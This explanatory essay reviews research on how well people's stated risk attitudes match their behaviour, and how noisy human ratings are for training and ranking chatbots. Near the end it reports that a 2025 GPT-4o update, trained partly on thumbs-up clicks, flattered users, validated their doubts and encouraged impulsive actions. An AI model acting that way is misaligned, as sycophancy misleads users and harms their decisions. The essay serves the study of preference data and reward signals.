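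Averaging over thousands of answers tends to cancel out random clicks, but not a snap reaction that a user has every time. That reaction looks like a fast, consistent choice, from which the drift-diffusion model would estimate a strong preference.

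## Do stated risk attitudes match what people do?

A robo-advisor could check a client's doubtful answer about risk against her behaviour, but a mismatch doesn't prove that she answered carelessly. Even people who answer carefully often don't act in line with their stated risk attitudes. A client who says she would accept a possible 40% loss for the chance of a 30% return may have read the question carefully, even if her retirement savings have been in a cash fund for eight years.

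### Questions, tasks and records

Researchers learn about risk attitudes from three main sources. In self-reports, people describe themselves, as in the 0-to-10 question, or say how likely they would be to do something risky, such as white-water rafting. In tasks, people take small risks, usually for real money. Examples are the lottery list and a simulated balloon that earns more with every pump until it bursts. Field behaviour is what people do in ordinary life, such as holding stocks, smoking or working for themselves.

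Economists have tended to trust tasks more than self-reports, because people can lose money by choosing badly in a task but risk nothing by calling themselves bold. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, argue that evidence should decide which measures to trust, and they apply three tests. Temporal stability is how closely people keep the same order, from most to least cautious, when researchers measure them again later. Convergent validity is how well different measures of the same thing agree. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts real behaviour.

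### Self-reports are steadier than tasks

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough single comparison. In it, 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a day on 39 measures of risk taking, and 109 of them repeated them all six months later. The largest comparison is a meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combines data on 579,114 respondents from 57 samples. It estimates each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

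| | Self-reports | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the same measure six months later (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with the same measure five years later (Mata and colleagues) | About 0.5 | About 0.2 |
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with other measures of the same kind (Frey and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with other measures of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.20 |

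Self-reports do better than tasks in every row of the table. Their stability hardly declines between five and ten years and is only slightly below that of personality traits such as extraversion. The five-year figure for tasks is quite uncertain, because few researchers have asked people to repeat lottery choices after so long.

A stable answer could still be wrong, since someone who likes to think of himself as daring may say so every year. Frey and colleagues point to research on impulsivity, a related trait, where self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew the person. Task results correlated with those descriptions at about 0.1. Friends can share someone's mistaken view of himself, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

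Frey and colleagues put the correlation between self-reports and tasks at 0.06, which is the most important figure for checking answers. Bagaïni and colleagues find correlations of around 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* gives 0.5 as the minimum correlation that two measures of the same thing should have. With a correlation of 0.1, someone whose answer is two standard deviations bolder than average still has about a 42% chance of taking fewer risks than average in the task.

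The tasks are a large part of the problem, since their results don't match each other either. Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each task, and people's average ranks looked almost like averages of random rankings. A companion paper, *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017), looked for a common underlying attitude by modelling how people made their choices. According to the Basel-Berlin Risk Study, the project behind both papers, people used very different strategies from task to task, and even the models' estimates of their risk attitudes were inconsistent.

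Tasks also measure things other than risk attitude. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and number skills described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. In tasks there was no such link on average, and the results varied widely with how each task presented its choices. In Andersson and colleagues' two lottery lists, for example, the same mistakes made people look cautious on one list and bold on the other.

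### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Two noisy measures can't agree closely even if they measure exactly the same thing. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the attitudes underneath, and $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the correlation that researchers observe is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If a self-report and a task measured the same attitude perfectly apart from random error, their correlation would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With Bagaïni and colleagues' reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, this is only 0.39. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.1 by 0.39 implies a true one of about 0.26. With Frey and colleagues' retest correlations of 0.68 and 0.46, the square root is 0.56, so an observed correlation of 0.06 implies a true one of about 0.11.

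These are rough calculations from averages. Frey and colleagues applied the correction separately to each pair of measures, and the gap between self-reports and tasks remained. They also warn against relying on the correction for measures with reliabilities below 0.7. If both measures have a reliability of 0.25, the correction multiplies the observed correlation, and any error in it, by four.

Bagaïni and colleagues tested the noise explanation another way, by checking whether less reliable measures agree less with other measures. Reliability explained under 1% of the variation in agreement. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11%, and whether they were the same kind of measure explained 7.5%.

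A better correction is to measure everything twice. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed this method in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, using data from Caltech students. If a student makes a random slip on one lottery list, she is unlikely to make the same slip on a second, so whatever her two sets of answers have in common should come from her attitude. The method uses each list to filter the noise out of the other. *How serious is the measurement error problem in risk aversion tasks* finds that noise makes up about half of the variation in four common tasks, even when people repeat them in the same session.

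Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, measured the risk preferences of 4,282 employed and self-employed people in the Netherlands. The participants answered four questions on a 0-to-10 scale, about risk in general and in their finances, careers and health. They also completed several tasks in which one in five could win up to €186.

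| Pair of measures | Correlation as measured | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| General question and financial question | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Lottery list with changing chances and list with a changing sure amount | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| General question and list with changing chances | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Financial question and list with changing chances | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Health question and list with changing chances | 0.09 | 0.15 |

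Noise hid a good deal of agreement between lottery lists. It explains much less of the gap between self-reports and tasks, where no correlation exceeds 0.39 even after correction for noise. Gillen and colleagues' students showed a similar pattern. Bokern and colleagues report that correlations among the four measures in that study ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before correction and from 0.19 to 0.71 after it.

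The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which is reasonable for random clicks but not for every kind of careless answer. If someone clicks the top option or reads the scale backwards both times, the error repeats and the method counts it as part of their attitude. This may affect the Dutch tasks more than the questions. Participants answered the questions in two sessions, in May and June 2020, but completed both versions of a task in a single session, so a misunderstanding could easily carry over.

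### Which measure predicts real life?

Bokern and colleagues could also link their participants to official records of savings, investments, debts and employment. This avoids a common problem in such research, where people report both their attitude and their behaviour, and a flattering self-image can bias both reports.

After correction for noise, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the financial risk question were 11 percentage points more likely to have investments such as stocks or bonds. Those who scored similarly higher on the career question were 12 points more likely to be self-employed. Each of the four questions was related to at least six of the study's seven behaviours, whereas no task was related to more than three, and those links were mostly small. Correcting for noise strengthened the existing links, but the tasks were still not good predictors.

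This may be partly because some participants were confused or inattentive. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who had made no contradictory choices, had answered every comprehension question correctly and had rated the instructions 10 out of 10 for clarity. In this group, a difference of one standard deviation on the lottery list with changing chances was associated with a 10-percentage-point difference in the likelihood of having investments, compared with 2 points in the full sample. Results for most other behaviours improved little.

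Mata and colleagues reached a similar view from older and more limited evidence. Self-reports of risk taking and related traits had predicted drug use, teenage pregnancy and financial security, but comparable evidence for tasks was lacking.

This is good news for systems that ask questions, but it doesn't mean that each person's behaviour should match their answer. Only 30% of the Dutch participants had investments. For people one standard deviation bolder than average about money, roughly a 7 on the scale, that share would rise by 11 percentage points, so about six in ten would still have none. A robo-advisor that treated a bold answer from someone without investments as a sign of carelessness would flag most of its bold clients.

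### What people think about when they answer

The general risk question is vague, so it seems odd that it predicts behaviour better than a carefully designed task with real money. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany to answer the question and then explain what they had been thinking of.

Most respondents had thought about their own experiences and behaviour. Investments, relationships, traffic and careers came up most often. Gambling, which most tasks resemble, came up far less, and people regretted it more often than other risks. Some answers were very personal, such as "buying a horse and never telling your partner", and one elderly respondent mentioned getting into the bathtub.

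The explanations were informative, although their median length was only ten words. Nine readers who saw only these texts guessed each writer's answer on the 0-to-10 scale. Their average guesses correlated with the actual answers at 0.27, much higher than the typical correlation between a self-report and a task.

Arslan and colleagues conclude that people infer what they are like from what they have done, much as an economist would. They can also consider things an outsider can't see, such as whether they quit a job as a risk they chose gladly, on an impulse they regretted the next day, or because they had no other option. A self-report can therefore summarize years of high-stakes decisions, rather than the few minutes of low-stakes ones that a lottery task records.

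That also explains why a careful answer may not match a particular behaviour. A user of the travel agent AI might answer 9 because she once left a secure job to start a company, yet still like to be at the airport three hours early. She answered truthfully, but about her career rather than travel. In the Dutch data, the career question best predicted self-employment, and the health question best predicted ignoring social-distancing advice. A mismatch is more informative when the question and the behaviour concern the same sort of risk.

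These findings don't show how much thought people gave the question before answering. Respondents explained their answers afterwards, so some may have answered on impulse and then found memories that fit.

### Imaginary losses and real ones

People's answers can also differ from their behaviour when the stakes are large. Holt and Laury offered their lottery list at 20, 50 and 90 times the original amounts. People chose much as they had for a few dollars when the larger sums were hypothetical, but became much more cautious when the money was real. At 90 times the original amounts, the safe option pays $180 or $144 and the risky one pays $346.50 or $9. The risk of getting only $9 is easier to accept when the money is hypothetical.

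The difference between hypothetical and real choices seems to matter less at low stakes. Bokern and colleagues cite evidence that people behave much the same in risk tasks with modest incentives as with none. So hypothetical choices have some use, but they understate how cautious people become when a lot of real money is involved.

A robo-advisor's question about a 40% loss is a hypothetical choice with very high stakes. A client can read it carefully, think it over, choose the most risk-tolerant answer and still sell everything when the market falls. The firm would see a mismatch, but it would come from her misjudging how the loss would feel, not from carelessness.

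If everyone underestimated their caution by the same amount, a firm could still rank its clients correctly from most to least cautious. Arslan and colleagues point out that we know little about whether that ranking changes as stakes rise. The general risk question may be less affected by this problem than a hypothetical gamble, because people answer it by remembering large risks they have faced instead of imagining new ones.

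### Behaviour can be careless too

Comparing an answer with behaviour assumes that the person chose the behaviour. Many people's retirement savings are simply wherever their employer put them.

Choukhmane and de Silva (2024), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, used this to separate what American savers want from what they hold. They studied six firms that automatically enrolled new employees in a 401(k), an employer-provided retirement account. The default investment was at first a money market fund, which holds no stocks. The firms then changed it to a target date fund, which holds a large share of stocks. They compared 1,086 people hired in the year before the change with 1,321 hired in the year after.

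Within a year, 42% of the first group had moved some of their savings into stocks, while only 5% of the second group had moved out of them. If the two groups have similar preferences, between 42% and 95% of savers want stocks. The other 53% would keep whatever they started with, so we can't tell from their accounts what they want.

The simplest way to estimate those passive savers' preferences is to assume they want the same things as the people who choose for themselves. Of the 47% whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 89% (42 out of 47) want stocks. Choukhmane and de Silva's estimate, which uses more detailed assumptions about how passive savers differ from active ones, is 94%. Across all the 401(k) plans in their data, which cover about 4 million employees, only 69% of savers held any stocks in their accounts. If the 94% estimate holds for them too, about a quarter of these savers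 would prefer to own stocks but don't.

Ignoring this inertia can produce strange estimates of risk attitude. When Choukhmane and de Silva fitted a model that treated every portfolio as a deliberate choice, employees who had to sign up for the 401(k) themselves appeared to have a risk aversion of 19 (the equivalent of $r$ in Holt and Laury's formula). Someone that risk-averse would give up an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 for a sure $52,000. For employees whose firms had enrolled them in a fund with stocks, the same model gave a risk aversion of about 2, at which a person would want nearly $67,000 to give up the same gamble. The groups differed mainly in whether they were hired before or after their employer changed the default. Once the model included a cost of about $160 for the trouble of changing a portfolio, a risk aversion of 2.5 fitted both groups.

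Savers might have kept the stocks because they took the default as advice from their employer. But people who left either default later chose similar shares of stocks, which suggests that the default hadn't changed what they wanted. The researchers also couldn't see accounts held elsewhere, though this is probably a minor problem because only about 5% of American households own stocks exclusively outside a retirement account. The results concern employees on moderate incomes and may not apply to richer investors who manage their own portfolios.

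The client with eight years of savings in cash may never have logged in to her retirement account. If so, the questionnaire could be the first time she has thought about risk, and her bold answer may be a better guide to what she wants than her cash holdings are. A robo-advisor could learn more from one transfer she made between funds than from all the years she left the money alone.

### When attentive people contradict themselves

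In Ellis and Huang's experiment, AI agents predicted people's lottery choices slightly better from earlier choices than from written instructions. The conditions favoured agreement between the instructions and the choices. The subjects had passed a comprehension quiz. They wrote their instructions right after making the first set of choices, which they could still look at, and had to stay on that screen for at least a minute. Both the instructions and the choices concerned the same sort of lottery and could affect their pay. Even so, the two agents working for the same person made different predictions in 25% of cases.

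Neither agent did much better than an agent with no information about the person, which got 65% of the choices right. The written instruction added only 6 percentage points, and the earlier choices added 9. A standard economic model that estimated each person's risk aversion did about as well as the better agent, at 75%. Almost all of the errors came from the harder questions. When one lottery was clearly better than the other, both agents were right at least 95% of the time.

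People's written instructions did worse mainly because they left things out. When a language model wrote an instruction from a person's 13 choices, an agent using it got 73% right. The model's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. Ellis and Huang attribute this to the difficulty of describing one's own preferences. A lack of effort would also produce short, vague instructions. Patient people's instructions matched their choices more closely, which could reflect either skill or willingness to make an effort.

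Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair of chances is the first divided by four, so under standard economic theory the preference should stay the same. Subjects could show up to four reversals of this kind. Each one lowered the accuracy of the agent with the instruction by 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent with the choices by 2.6. Among people with no reversals, the agents' accuracy did not clearly differ. A person whose attitude to risk depends on whether a prize is certain may know exactly what she wants but still need a long paragraph to explain it.

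The experiment judged agents by how well they predicted people's later choices, so it can't show whether people's earlier choices or their written instructions are closer to what they would want on reflection. Suppose a hasty subject always picks the lottery with the highest prize, although she sincerely writes that she prefers to play safe. An agent given her choices would score higher for predicting this habit than an agent that followed her instruction.

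Asking people which source to trust doesn't solve this. When they had to choose one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. When a single agent had both sources and they conflicted, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A user whose words and actions conflict could therefore get a different decision depending on which model the service uses.

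### How suspicious is a mismatch?

We can estimate how much a mismatch should raise the suspicion of carelessness. Suppose 10% of users click at random, and the system flags anyone whose answer is bolder than the typical user's while their behaviour is more cautious, or the reverse. It would flag half of the random clickers. If scores follow a bell curve and attentive people's answers correlate with their behaviour at $\rho$, the share of attentive people flagged is

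$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The table uses correlations from Frey and colleagues and from Bagaïni and colleagues. Their samples probably included some people who answered carelessly, so the correlations for attentive people may be a little higher.

| The answer is compared with | Correlation | Attentive people flagged | Chance that a flagged user is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery task | 0.10 | 47% | 10.6% |
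| A different self-report about risk | 0.41 | 37% | 13.2% |
| The same self-report six months earlier | 0.68 | 26% | 17.5% |

If a user's stated risk attitude conflicts with their choices in a lottery task, the chance that they answered carelessly rises only from 10% to 10.6%, so the task is hardly worth running. Comparing the stated attitude with another self-report works better, but most of the users it flags would still have answered carefully.

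Some contradictions are much more informative. If a client says she has never owned a fund, but the firm's records show that she bought three last year, she has made a factual mistake that no attitude to risk would explain. The traveller who has paid extra to avoid a long layover on every past trip, and now tells the agent she doesn't mind long layovers, is almost as clear a case, because her past choices were active, repeated and about exactly what the agent asked.

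Even a strong contradiction between what people say about risk and what they do doesn't show which is the better guide to their preferences. Bagaïni and colleagues note that real-life risk taking depends on opportunity, since people need a car to drive dangerously, and sometimes on addiction. A smoker who describes herself as cautious about her health may have read the question carefully and be trying to quit. If so, an assistant that changed her answer to match her behaviour would be supporting the habit she is trying to break.

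A match doesn't prove that someone was paying attention, either. When a question has two possible answers, half of the people who click at random will pick the one that matches their behaviour. A client who says she is comfortable with risk and holds mostly stocks may have clicked through both this year's questionnaire and her enrolment form eight years ago without reading them.

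## How reliable are the preferences people give to AI models?

Chatbots depend on people's answers too. Developers ask people to compare or rate replies, and use the results to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so its replies score well with the reward model. Users also click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some fill in a settings page with wishes such as "be concise". Bad ratings can change the replies that every user gets, whereas a robo-advisor that misinterprets an answer gives one client the wrong portfolio.

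Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, for which 1,500 people rated AI replies in late 2023. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote an opening prompt, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider's position to a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the score. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two replies per turn for them to rate.

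### Two scores for the same thing

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They used software to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In PRISM, they paired prompts from the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9. They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

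| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median rater's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 36% | 37% |

Ghafouri and colleagues take the last column to mean that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts she rated. A median across raters can differ this much from a pooled rate because it counts each rater equally, however many pairs she rated. For example, if one rater is consistent on 90 pairs and two others each contradict themselves on their only pair, the pooled rate is 2% and the median is 100%.

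That doesn't seem to be what happened here. An earlier draft reported that about 27% of PRISM raters had at least one inconsistent pair. If so, the median for these 683 pairs would be zero. The 56% appears to come from the 43,933 pairs the researchers used to check their results, 55% of which were inconsistent.

The extra pairs may have come from matching replies to the same prompt in PRISM. Four replies to one prompt make six pairs, so about 8,000 conversations could produce up to 48,000 pairs. If that is the explanation, most of the "inconsistencies" behind the 56% are people giving a good reply a higher score than a bad one.

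The PluriHarms rate is also too high, because only three of its seven pairs of prompts ask for the same thing. In the other four, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater had scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a consistent person should.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. In 17% of cases (47 of 281), a rater's two scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

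### The 44 identical replies

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. (More than half of the 136 involved different replies.) The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers then classified each case, mainly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such a reply.

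| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

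This method can't distinguish people with no opinion from people who weren't reading. The researchers put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk in the first category because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But a careless rater would also give a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next. In the third category, the researchers do think that the person who gave 47 to a repeated prompt hadn't read it properly.

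Some of the differences may have more ordinary causes. People scored replies side by side, so a plain greeting could score lower next to a warmer one than next to a broken one. After the opening turn, both replies came from the same model and could have been identical, so some of the 44 cases may be two scores given at the same moment. Because the researchers selected cases with a gap of at least 15 points, the 44 don't show how often people change their minds about identical replies.

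### How much of this is inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their raters' inconsistencies aren't simply due to inattention, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. They also point out that inconsistency depends on the wording and the type of content, which random clicking wouldn't explain.

The first reply is weak without figures for those raters, and none are given. The Mechanical Turk workers clicked in patterns but still got the instructed items right, so passing an attention check doesn't prove that someone read everything else. The second reply is stronger, and the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms allow a rough test of it.

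One of those pairs consisted of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied. Only 5% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Two random clicks on a 100-point scale would be more than 30 points apart 49% of the time ($0.7^2$), so at most about 10% of the raters can have been clicking at random. If the same people clicked at random throughout, they would account for at most about 5 percentage points of the inconsistency on any pair, but 24% of raters gave the reactor pair scores more than 30 points apart.

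The reworded reactor prompt also scored 15 points lower on average. Random clicks would leave the two averages equal, so they probably don't explain most of the inconsistency on that pair. Haste could still explain it, because a person who skims might react to "ignoring alarms" in the first version but miss "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" in the second.

A small retest suggests that weak preferences are the hardest to reproduce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two AI replies they would rather receive, and discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of missing answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. For preferences they had originally called slight, the figure was 59% (17 of 29), which is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

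A single answer is more reliable than these figures make it look, because either answer can be the odd one out. If a person gives their usual answer with probability $p$ each time, the two answers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 68% therefore corresponds to a $p$ of 80%. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the data cleaner but removes the cases where people found the two replies almost equally good.

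### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers might train on. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and child harm. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the rater's scores in random sets of prompts}}$$

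A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within the theme as across prompts picked at random. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

These ratios don't come from repeated questions, though. Someone who sees little harm in asking how a school records grades but a lot of harm in asking for pupils' personal details gets a higher ratio for drawing that distinction, so removing "inconsistent" raters could remove some of the most careful ones.

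Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes people more permissive, but carelessness could produce the same pattern. People who click at random average about 50 whatever the prompt, so they will look more permissive than attentive people if attentive people find most of the prompts harmful.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. It isn't clear which result the 18.6% figure describes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

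### Random votes on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. This stops people from voting for a famous name, but it also gives curious visitors a reason to click any option just to see the names.

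*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) replaced some of 55,000 votes from the site with random ones and measured the effect on the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

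With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places. The direction was mostly luck, since Llama-2-13b-chat fell with 5% random votes and rose with 10%. To see why, suppose model A should win a share $P$ of its comparisons with model B. If a share $q$ of voters click at random between the two, A wins

$$(1-q)P + \frac{q}{2}$$

On the leaderboard's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A model that should win 70% of the time has a lead of 147 points. If 10% of votes are random, it wins 68% of the time and its lead shrinks to 131. Random votes shrink all leads in a similar way, so they make good and bad models look more alike but should mostly leave their order unchanged. Changes in order come from chance, which matters most when models are close together and have few votes. The three test models appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons. By then the live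 site had collected about 2 million votes, so the same share of random clicks should move its rankings less.

Very few votes can decide a close contest, even when nobody is careless. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the rankings at the top.

Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues chose 10% as a thought experiment, and they explain why the real figure is hard to find. They asked four computer science students to judge replies to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and as much time as they wanted. The students' agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Since careful people can disagree this much, a vote that differs from everyone else's is weak evidence of carelessness.

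Zhao and colleagues suggest checking each person's votes together rather than one at a time. People disagree about single replies but tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so a person whose votes imply a strange ranking may be clicking at random. Outside researchers may not be able to run this check. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) doesn't identify voters, and one person may have cast many of the votes.

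### What people ask for and what they reward

Even a careful answer can give a chatbot little useful information. Settings pages tend to ask about broad qualities, as did the survey that PRISM participants completed before their conversations. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked whether the importance that 1,396 participants gave to seven of these qualities matched how they later rated 29,347 replies.

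For each quality, the researchers measured a text feature that should go with it, such as cautious phrases for safety. The matching feature raised scores only slightly more among people who gave the quality higher priority. The average effect was 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. Length had a much larger effect, although the survey never asked about it. Among replies to the same prompt, those longer by one standard deviation scored 5.6 points higher, with other features held equal.

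A second test suggests that careless survey answers don't explain this result. Cautious phrases in a reply were almost unrelated to whether people thought it was safe, so the researchers replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of each model. People who gave a quality higher priority gave relatively higher scores to models that others found strong on it, by 0.93 points on average. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities, a pattern that random survey answers couldn't have produced.

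There was also little obvious straight-lining. Only 33 participants rated all seven qualities as equally important, and some of them may have meant it. Many people wanted nearly everything, with helpfulness and factual accuracy both averaging around 89 out of 100.

Comments about specific replies were more useful for predicting how people felt about length. The researchers used rules to find requests for shorter or longer replies in participants' written feedback. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, and people who had asked for longer replies gave more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably improve these predictions. The rules missed roughly four out of five requests, so a program that detects them more accurately might get more information from the feedback.

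People's own comments about length and style did little to help predict which replies they would prefer. A model trained on everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly. Adding a person's comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

### Too few conversations to know someone

Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they reward length. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated their tastes from each, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

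Simulations showed that so little data can be expected to give this result even when people have stable tastes. For length, simulated people with realistic differences produced a correlation of 0.044 between halves of about three conversations each. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, which shows how reliability rises with the number of questions, also works for conversations. By that formula, raising reliability from 0.044 to 0.7 takes about 51 times as much data, or roughly 150 conversations. This rough figure suggests that a chatbot can't learn someone's taste in length from a few days of ratings.

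Careless ratings would add to this noise, but attentive people's preferences also vary. The weight a person gave to a reply's length varied between conversations at least as much as between people. Some of this variation was sensible, since people gave longer replies more credit when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

### Old preferences in new models

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested personalization by bringing back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four versions of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. The first was the ordinary model. They fine-tuned the second (trained it further) on all the PRISM ratings together. The third also learned a separate profile for each person from that person's 2023 ratings. The fourth received a written description of the user, based on demographics alone or on a fuller summary of their preferences. Participants didn't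 know which version was which.

| Version | Share of trials in which people preferred its first reply |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, with a personal profile | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings improved on the ordinary model by 6.5 percentage points, and adding the personal profile improved it by another 3.3, though this second gain was borderline statistically significant. After a full conversation, people didn't clearly rank either fine-tuned version first more often than the other, though the personal one scored 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

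Out-of-date preferences are probably not the main reason for the small gain. When participants saw the description of an ideal AI they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This may overstate how stable their preferences were, since agreeing with your own words takes little effort, and 47% chose to edit the text. But the edits were mostly small, even though the share of participants who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

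Noise is a more likely reason. Participants ranked and scored the four versions at the end of each conversation, and they gave their top-ranked version the highest score only 69% of the time. These errors largely cancel out across a whole population, but a personal profile has to rely on one person's ratings, and PRISM had an average of about 46 per person.

Kirk and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people who disagree about a lot may still want similar things from a chatbot. They also note that the shared version had learned from these same participants, so it may already have suited the topics they liked to discuss. The experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes. It may also understate the problem of careless ratings, because people who come back for a 52-minute study two years later are probably more conscientious than those who don't.

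The written descriptions did worse than no personalization, largely because they led to shorter replies. The odds that people would choose a first reply rose by 57% for every extra 100 characters. Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple descriptions, and they expect this method to work better with leading models.

### Thumbs up for flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in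 GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Feedback that favors flattering replies probably comes from people who read the reply, enjoy being told they are right and click thumbs-up. Some of them might change their minds a week later, which would make their feedback hasty. Careless clicks are an unlikely cause, because someone who clicks without reading is as likely to reward a blunt reply as a flattering one, so these clicks would cancel out.

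How strongly people favour replies that agree with them is disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the replies in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. One set, HH-RLHF, comes from paid workers who chose the more helpful reply, and another, Community Alignment, comes from people in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
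|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

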